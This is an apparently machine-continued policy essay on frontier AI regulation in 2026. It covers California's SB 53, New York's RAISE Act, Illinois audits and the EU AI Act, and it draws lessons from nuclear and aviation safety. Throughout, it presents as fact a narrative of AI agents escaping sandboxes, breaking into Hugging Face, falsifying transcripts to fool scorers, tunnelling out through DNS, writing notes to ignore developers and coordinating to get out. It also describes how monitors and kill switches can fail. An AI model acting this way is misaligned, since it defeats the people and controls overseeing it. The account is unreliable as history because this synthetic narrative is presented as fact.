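The company whose model killed sixty hospital patients might therefore have complied with SB 53. If its framework never mentioned inspecting gateways and it reported the deaths on time, the state would have little to fine it for. The families could still sue for negligence, because SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place.

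### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York went through a similar change. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but wanted it to be more specific. In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it close to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

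The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and has no such bar. It is still somewhat tougher than SB 53. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and pay up to $3 million for repeated violations. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and the regulator can write further rules. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

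The AI safety law that Illinois's governor signed on July 6 is the first in any state to require a yearly independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits start in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that auditors must have expertise in frontier models and no financial conflicts, and must examine a company's internal controls as well as its compliance.

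The federal government might override all three state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 11, 2025 executive order in which President Trump directed agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court, or Congress would have to act. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (July 2026) concluded that the three states had in effect created a national framework without federal action.

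The administration has other ways to restrain a developer. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public, as Klonick recounts.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce danger as well as describe it. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

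A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail, and a company can follow it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The Code's safety chapter covers four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also requires companies to assign responsibility for these risks to particular people, give them enough resources, and promote a "healthy risk culture" in which staff can raise concerns without retaliation. Of all these rules, the one on risk culture deals most directly with carelessness, but a regulator would find it hard to measure a company's culture, let alone prove that it was unhealthy.

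| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| **Central duty** | Take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a detailed safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
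| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the Code) |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

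For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, the European maximum is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

### How company frameworks work

Frontier developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to. A typical framework defines *capability thresholds*, which are abilities that would make a model much more dangerous. For each threshold, it specifies a test and the safeguards the company must have once a model reaches it.

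The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for each type of risk it tracks. A model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI must then put adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. At "Critical", the higher threshold, OpenAI needs safeguards while it is still developing the model.

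Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds *critical capability levels*. The September 2025 version includes early warning tests, meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. Suppose a developer's threshold is success on 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and its newest model manages 30% at the start of March and 50% at the start of June. At that rate, its newest model will reach 60% in mid-July, but the next test isn't until September. With an alert set at 40%, the company would start work on safeguards in June.

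Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally assigned models to "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the safety levels used in biology laboratories. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed those protections. A February 2026 revision relies more on regular risk reports like the ones METR has reviewed.

This structure suits dangers that grow with a model's ability, such as help with biological weapons. It works less well against carelessness, partly because the tests themselves can be dangerous. A company that tests for a hacking threshold usually has to remove safeguards, as OpenAI did before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A framework can therefore require a company to use an unreleased model in one of the riskiest ways. The 2025 frameworks were much more specific about what a company should do after a test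 result than about how to run the test safely.

### What the rules would have caught in 2026

SB 53 has no rule about when to stop a test, so it did not by itself require OpenAI to stop the run that its staff let continue on June 27. A company's framework must explain how the company responds to "critical safety incidents", but the agents' takeover of an internal service probably wasn't one, because it injured nobody.

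SB 1047 would have come closer. A developer's protocol would have had to describe in detail when the company would shut its model down, so that an outsider could check whether it had complied. OpenAI's on-call staff might then have had a written rule to apply. But the bill required these conditions only for a *full* shutdown, which includes halting the model's training and every copy the developer controls. A company could have reserved such a drastic step for something much worse than the events of June.

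A law is harder to apply to the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests, because neither Anthropic nor its contractor knew about it. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and New York's law gives 72 hours after the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. A company that watches its tests closely will therefore have more to report than one that rarely looks, so a reporting law works much better if it also requires monitoring.

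SB 53's rules on internal use have a similar weakness. Large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that if a reporting duty depends on risk assessments with no minimum standard, companies have a reason to skip them or do them less rigorously. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the assessments public, but a late amendment replaced them with these confidential summaries, according to a California Legislature analysis.

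SB 53 requires the fuller report on a new model only when the company "deploys" it, which means making it available to third parties for use. Internal use doesn't count, and neither does giving the model to a contractor for testing, as Anthropic did.

Illinois' audits are the most likely to find ordinary carelessness, because an auditor examining internal controls could ask who checks that a sandbox is sealed before each test and ask to see the records. But the first audits are more than a year away, and the agents that escaped in 2026 took only days to do so.

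### Incidents that need not be reported

Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. Only California's law was in force at the time, but New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as a death or an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

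METR has since published findings that make the fourth category somewhat easier to satisfy. The falsified transcripts look like deception, but a court might not count the automatic scorer they were meant to fool as part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring".

The agents' behavior also seems to have fallen outside the purpose of the test, which was to measure hacking inside a sandbox. Arnold and Llerena consider the last requirement the hardest to meet, because the breach did limited damage and fell far short of mass casualties. Their reasoning is less convincing now that METR has described hundreds of agents joining the attack, but a company's lawyers could still reasonably advise that the breach was not reportable.

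OpenAI's voluntary account was far more informative than a mandatory report would have been. California's form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

SB 1047 would have required earlier reports. It would have covered any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm through a model's autonomous behavior or a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, even if nobody was hurt. If the attack that OpenAI's staff traced on June 27 met that standard, the company would have had to tell the attorney general by about June 30, eight days before the agents got past their isolation again. A report might not have stopped the agents, but somebody outside the company could have asked why the test was still running.

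Arnold and Llerena would extend reporting to unexpected events and security failures, whether or not they cause harm. To limit the burden on companies, a company could file a brief notice first and the details later, and regulators would keep trade secrets confidential. Arnold and Llerena would also give regulators power to investigate, since nobody can predict every question that a strange incident will raise. These proposals fit the evidence from 2026 well. The main drawback is that officials might receive more reports than they could read, so they would need enough technical staff to pick out the important ones.

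The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a different proposal in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies with $500 million in AI revenue to report safety incidents and build the means to shut down, slow or suspend their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. The events of June support Klonick's objection to off switches, because OpenAI's staff could already have stopped the run but saw no need to. The bill's reporting requirement might do more good than its shutdown requirement if it covers near misses.

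### Does Europe's research exemption cover an escape?

The European Commission is the first regulator to test whether its rules cover an AI model's escape from a laboratory. In October 2026, its AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the questions cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One security question is whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

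*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that the Commission may open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission also wants to know whether the agents attacked any organizations based in the EU.

Both companies could answer that the AI Act does not apply. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers models that escape a test, and some lawyers think it does not.

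Both sides have reasonable arguments. The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", but that phrase means deliberately trying out a system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic both meant their tests to be sealed. The Commission has a better argument from the Act's duty to reduce systemic risks, which includes risks from a model's *development*. That word would add little if everything before release were exempt. The companies could reply that it refers to further development of models already on sale.

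The case may therefore differ from model to model. One of Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7. If customers were already using that model, Anthropic could hardly describe the test as pre-release research. The exemption gives much more protection to the unreleased models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as evidence that a company failed to assess its risks properly during internal research. A court might accept that, but the Commission would be relying on an untested reading of the Act.

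The Commission can impose by far the largest fines of any regulator, but if the lawyers who doubt its power are right, it has little control over the stage at which most of the 2026 escapes happened.

### The cost of making a promise

A published framework can turn a voluntary precaution into a legal obligation. SB 53 lets each large developer choose most of its own safety rules and penalizes it for breaking them. A violation may also help an injured person who sues, because SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks, and breaking a statute can count as proof of negligence. If several developers adopt the same precaution, a jury may expect it of the others too.

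This gives a company a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to stop any hacking test within an hour of a security alert, while another promises to "respond appropriately". Each receives 40 alerts in a year and stops the test within an hour 38 times. The first has broken its framework twice and could owe California $2 million, while the second, which was just as careful, has probably not broken its framework at all. The penalty is small for a frontier developer, but the specific promise could cost it far more in a lawsuit over one of the late responses.

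Vague wording has already caused one dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and called the framework's wording ambiguous.

It is harder to show that fear of liability has made companies weaken their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped from its framework a commitment not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready, but it mainly blamed competition. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but that clause is older than SB 53.

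Kierans and colleagues expect documentation to help careful companies. They cite research on nuclear operators in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that thorough records of good governance could reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. That is plausible for a company that reliably does what it has written down, but less reassuring for one still working out which precautions it can keep up as its models change every few months.

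SB 53 slightly discourages developers from weakening their safety frameworks, since they must publish any material change and their reasons for it within 30 days. SB 1047 would have done more by treating a protocol better than those of comparable developers as evidence of reasonable care, so an ambitious promise could have helped a company in court as well as hurt it. It also required promises precise enough for an outsider to check, which would have ruled out vague ones such as "respond appropriately". New York's regulator may be able to require similar precision if it uses its rulemaking power to define what it means to describe a precaution "in detail".

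## What should reasonable care consist of for a frontier developer?

California's SB 53 leaves frontier developers to write most of their own safety rules, so it matters what those rules should contain. Aviation, nuclear power and offshore drilling have spent decades learning how to check safety barriers, halt operations, study near misses and get bad news to people who can act on it. Their experience gives some idea of which practices work and how they fail. AI developers adopted versions of several of these practices in the second half of 2026, mostly because of the break-in at Hugging Face.

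### How much precaution is enough?

A British coal miner died when an unsupported stretch of underground roadway collapsed. His employer, the National Coal Board, had a defense if preventing the collapse was not "reasonably practicable", and it argued that shoring up every roadway in its mines would cost too much. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949). Lord Justice Asquith explained that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it, and may leave the risk in place only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The employer has to prove the disproportion.

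Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires nearly every employer to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", including risks to the public. Unlike the Hand formula, this rule can require a precaution that costs several times the harm it would prevent on average. In that formula's terms, the employer must pay a cost, B, of up to

B = d × (reduction in P) × L

where d is the multiple at which the cost becomes grossly disproportionate. There is no fixed value for d. In evidence about a planned nuclear power station in the 1980s, HSE, the British safety regulator, suggested up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

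In the earlier example, a $2 million sandbox check would prevent $1 million of harm on average, so the developer may skip it under the Hand formula. If d is 3, the developer must spend up to $3 million to prevent that harm, so it must do the check.

A larger multiple doesn't help anyone estimate the probability of a disaster. It does shift the burden of a bad estimate onto the developer, which is fair when the developer takes a risk for its own benefit and strangers suffer the harm. But it can also be wasteful, since a developer that withheld a useful medical model because of a small risk might do more harm than good. The British rule therefore suits internal tests better than product releases, because the public gains little when a company saves money on a sandbox.

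### Checking that the sandbox is sealed

During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, backup pumps started but delivered no water to the steam generators for eight minutes, because somebody had left two valves closed after a test. The closed valves did not cause the meltdown, but they added to the operators' confusion. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later told plants to have a second qualified person check that staff had put important equipment back in its proper position.

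A developer could do the same before each dangerous test. Somebody who did not build the sandbox would run a program inside it that tries to reach the outside world by every known route, and the test would start only if every attempt failed. The program would keep trying during the test in case an engineer changed a setting. A check like this would have revealed the open internet connection in Anthropic's and Meta's tests within minutes.

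It would not have found the unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents used. A developer has to attack its own sandbox to find those. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes how the company now does this. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. Frontier training runs behind three barriers: a sandbox that limits what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates the model from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

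OpenAI tightened its isolation in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described controls designed so that one compromised component could not open a route to the internet by itself. On September 20, an agent in training found a gap and sent questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI then blocked this route in two independent layers. This is a good reason to repeat the checks, since a company can believe it has a second barrier when it doesn't.

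### Stopping a run

A US nuclear plant's license contains *limiting conditions for operation*. If one of the emergency cooling systems breaks, for example, staff typically have 72 hours to fix it before they must begin shutting the reactor down. Nobody has to show that the reactor is in danger. The plant's owner and the NRC settle these conditions in advance, when no one is under pressure to keep the power on.

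In 2023, UK government guidance recommended that AI companies set risk thresholds in advance and be ready to pause if their safeguards fell short. OpenAI did this on August 7, 2026, when it could not rule out that its Astra model had "Critical" hacking ability. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By August 18 it had also halted reinforcement learning (training that uses rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

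A threshold based on ability gives staff little guidance on what to do when something unexpected happens, but OpenAI's August rules also cover this. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule would probably have stopped the run that staff let continue in June.

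The September escape was an early test of the new arrangements. Monitors noticed the agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the job. If the alert was in the top category, that was about two hours too long. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch had failed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

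OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The system acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if researchers have not built a stop function into their programs. If the system itself fails, the models stop.

A fast switch only helps if staff are willing to use it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon had the authority to stop work, and US investigators listed their failure to do so among the causes of the blowout. Staff need to practice stopping runs and to see that nobody suffers for a false alarm. False alarms usually waste little time. Forty mistaken stops a year, at three hours each, would take 120 hours, or about 1.4% of the year. Monitoring takes more resources. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly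 20% of what the monitored models use.

### Learning from near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, was partly a response to that crash. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Analysts may phone the reporter before removing identifying details, and they pass urgent warnings to the industry. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

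NASA's aviation reporting system has received more than two million reports, so people in aviation seem to trust it. It is harder to say how many lives it has saved, because flying also became safer for many other reasons. The reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many people didn't report it. They also help only if somebody acts on them. After the first 737 MAX crash, and four months before the second, an American captain reported that the plane's manual was "almost criminally insufficient".

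OpenAI now has its own procedure for disclosing misbehavior by its models. Any employee may flag a suspected case, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, while complex cases take longer. The first batch included a model that had written instructions in its own notes to ignore developers' messages, and agents that had uploaded a workbook to a public site despite orders to use only local files. Nobody was hurt in any of these cases, and SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report them.

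But OpenAI decides what to publish, and the earliest of those incidents was almost a year old. An industry-wide system like aviation's would let an engineer at any developer report in confidence to a neutral body. If one customer of a testing contractor found an internet connection open, the others could check theirs the same day. The confidentiality should cover the report but not the underlying facts, so that an injured person could still obtain the company's logs in a lawsuit. Companies would then have less reason to avoid looking for dangers, but would still face the consequences of any harm.

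The worst cases need an independent investigation as well as a report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says METR documented 44 incidents across the major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the most serious ones. Investigators would interview staff, run the models involved and search the training data for anything that had rewarded similar behavior. A full investigation could take months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts first.

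### One place for every warning

Before the July break-in, different people at OpenAI each had part of the evidence but nobody combined it, a problem that a better alarm would not have solved.

US nuclear plants keep a single list of problems, called a *corrective action program*. Any worker can add a problem, such as a dripping valve or a confusing instruction, and staff from several departments regularly review new entries together. The system works only if the reviewers look for connections between entries instead of closing them one by one. NASA's list of unresolved shuttle problems was weak in this respect.

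An AI developer's list should include security alerts, unexplained outages, complaints from researchers and strange passages in transcripts. Each entry should name the model and run involved, so that searching for a run brings up every entry about it. A small team with authority to stop a run should be on duty at all hours. Control Room could help because it records which jobs are running and where.

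### Inspectors with a desk in the building

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear plant. They can go almost anywhere without warning and attend the plant's meetings, and they generally move on within seven years to keep them from becoming too friendly with the staff. But inspectors on site can still miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. Congress's Government Accountability Office later reported that the resident inspectors had known about clogged air filters and acid deposits on the lid but had not understood what they meant.

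Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR. The groups publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

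These arrangements are new and have not yet been shown to prevent an incident. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority, METR's staff are there at the developer's invitation and have no legal power to stop a run. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes requiring every frontier developer to admit such evaluators and letting the government block a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Inspectors with a legal right of access could displease a developer without risking being shut out.

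### When staff object

Inspectors depend on employees who will talk to them. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

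The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company has to control some information, such as details of a flaw it has not yet fixed. But even a justified dismissal can frighten other staff if they can't tell what they may say to an evaluator. To prevent this, the company and its evaluators should agree in advance on a written rule about what staff may share and how. Somebody outside the management chain should also review the dismissal of any safety employee who has recently raised a concern. OpenAI's incident procedure lets overruled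 employees appeal to senior leadership, but that doesn't help if their disagreement is with senior leadership.

American law bars nuclear companies from punishing workers who raise safety concerns, and the Labor Department can order a company to rehire workers it fired for doing so. SB 53 gives some AI safety staff similar protection when they report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators among those recipients, so an employee who spoke only to METR might not be protected.

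| Practice | Main cost | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent isolation checks | A short delay before each run, and skilled people or models to attack the sandbox | Run a separate probe from inside the sandbox, and compare the record of checks with the list of runs |
| Preset stopping conditions | Computing power for monitors, and work lost to false alarms | Stage a harmless escape without notice and time the response |
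| Near-miss reports | Analysts' time and some embarrassment | Read a random sample of transcripts and see whether the company had reported what they contain |
| A single list of warnings | A team on duty day and night | Choose an old alert and trace who saw it and what they decided |
| Outside inspectors | Staff time and a greater risk of leaks | Publish every request for access that the company refused |
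| Protection for objectors | Slower dismissals, including some that are justified | Survey staff anonymously and interview those who leave |

### Safety cases

In 1988, an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. Britain later began requiring offshore operators to produce a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The operator has to explain why its own installation is safe, not just follow a list of rules.

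In a safety case for a hacking test, a developer might claim that the test will not harm outsiders. The developer could support this by arguing that the agents cannot reach the internet, that monitors would notice within minutes if they did, and that staff would stop them before they did damage. Each claim needs evidence, such as the results of a probe or a timed drill. Setting out the argument this way helps a critic find weak points, such as the possibility that an agent that broke out of the sandbox could also switch off the monitor.

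A safety case also goes out of date when a model's use changes. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Staff can give a model access to the internet and to the company's source code and internal messages. The safety case then has to rely on monitoring and evidence that the model behaves well, because the model is no longer isolated.

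OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

Aircraft safety cases can be bad too. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Leaking fuel had probably touched a hot pipe. The plane had a recent safety case that should have identified that danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review (2009), called it a "lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had presented the work as complete while about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave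 blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, which turned writing the safety case into a paperwork exercise.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgment while companies pressed them to approve, and Westover expects that dangerous work would continue "with a stamp of approval". Westover also compares waiting for a safety case to fail to waiting until the edge of a cliff before braking.

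This criticism is much stronger for claims about a model than for claims about a test. An engineer can show that a computer has no internet connection, but cannot yet show that a model would never try to get one. Developers should therefore start with safety cases for tests, and any safety case for a whole model should admit which claims they cannot support. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping these documents short and understandable to the people running the system. He preferred the name "risk case" because "safety case" encourages writers to assume that the system is safe.

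### Whether to restart

Suppose a developer is testing 5,000 agents on hacking tasks when a file service inside the company crashes on a Friday night. By Sunday, engineers have found and patched the fault that let it crash. The logs show heavy traffic from the test, but nobody knows what the agents were doing on the service. Each day of delay costs $2 million, and a rival is about to release a model. The managers have to decide whether to restart the test.

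The patch deals with how the service failed, but it does not explain the traffic. Imagine that agents breaking the rules cause 20 of every 1,000 such crashes, and that heavy traffic accompanies 18 of those 20. Of the 980 ordinary crashes, 49 also involve heavy traffic. The chance that the agents were breaking the rules is then

18 ÷ (18 + 49) ≈ 27%

Suppose that, if they were, restarting would carry a one-in-five chance of a break-in that cost outsiders $50 million. The average harm from restarting now is

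0.27 × 0.2 × $50 million = $2.7 million

A two-day investigation that removed this risk would cost $4 million. Under the Hand formula, the managers could restart without investigating, but the British rule with a multiple of 3 would require them to spend up to $8.1 million to avoid the harm, so they would have to investigate.

Real managers would not have these numbers on a Sunday night, so the company should have decided beforehand when a run could restart. An unexplained outage during a hacking test should keep the run stopped, even after a patch. Those who want to restart it should have to justify doing so.

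Investigators would begin with the list of warnings, which might show that three weeks earlier another team had noticed agents leaving one another notes. They would read the transcripts from the hours before the crash, and METR's staff would see the same material if the company had admitted them. Somebody independent would then check the repaired sandbox for both the way out that engineers had closed and any others.

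Next, the company would replay the run with the new safeguards in place. OpenAI did something similar with an internal model, recreating situations in which the model had taken unauthorized actions. The new monitors caught considerably more of those actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. A replay cannot prove that the next run will be safe, but it can reveal a monitor that is not ready because it still misses a known failure.

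Someone who is not responsible for the schedule should decide whether to resume the test, and any objections should go into the written record. If the traffic came from a badly written task that made agents download the same file repeatedly, the test could resume on Tuesday. If the agents were cooperating to get out, the company should treat the outage as a security breach, report it, and later resume with perhaps 50 agents instead of 5,000. If nobody can explain the traffic, the test should resume only on machines with no outside connection. OpenAI restarted in July 2026 after fixing the known flaw, and its agents got out again the next day.

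### Rivals, small companies and paperwork

The most common objection is that a careful company will lose its lead to a careless one. This is a weak reason to skip an isolation check that takes minutes, but a stronger reason to avoid long pauses. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

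Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, modeled how much the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities and got a median of only two to three days, which they think is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continued. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. The same forecasters think this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept doing it.

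If Anthropic used the six weeks to protect its weights from thieves, the pause reduced a real danger even if it delayed the industry by only two days. But the estimate suggests that one company's caution gives everyone else very little extra time. Gaining more would require several companies to slow down together. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though they may find it hard to agree. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by developers along with government measures.

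An American rule would not bind Chinese developers. But *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. That is plausible while Chinese companies are behind, but it would not hold if they took the lead.

Small companies can more fairly complain about the cost. A $20 million annual safety program is trivial for a developer with $50 billion in sales but takes a fifth of the revenue of one with $100 million. The duties should therefore depend on what a model can do and how a company uses it. A startup whose model cannot hack anything does not need a red team. If its model can break into hospital computer systems, the startup should pay for the precautions or hire a shared testing service, just as a small drug company has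 to run proper trials.

Ritual compliance is the hardest problem because it can look like care, as the Nimrod's safety case did. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal procedures in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. Better templates alone will not prevent this, since a company can fill in a good template badly. Inspectors should test what a company does in practice as well as what it commits to in its documents.

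For example, an inspector could plant a harmless program that behaves like an escaping agent and see whether anybody stops it. Even then, a few successes prove little. If the company's staff and monitors missed 14% of escapes, the chance that they would still catch 20 in a row is

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

Inspectors would need to run roughly 300 drills without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the company misses fewer than 1% of escapes. Software could stage that many, but staff and monitors might learn to recognize the drills, so inspectors would have to keep inventing new ones.
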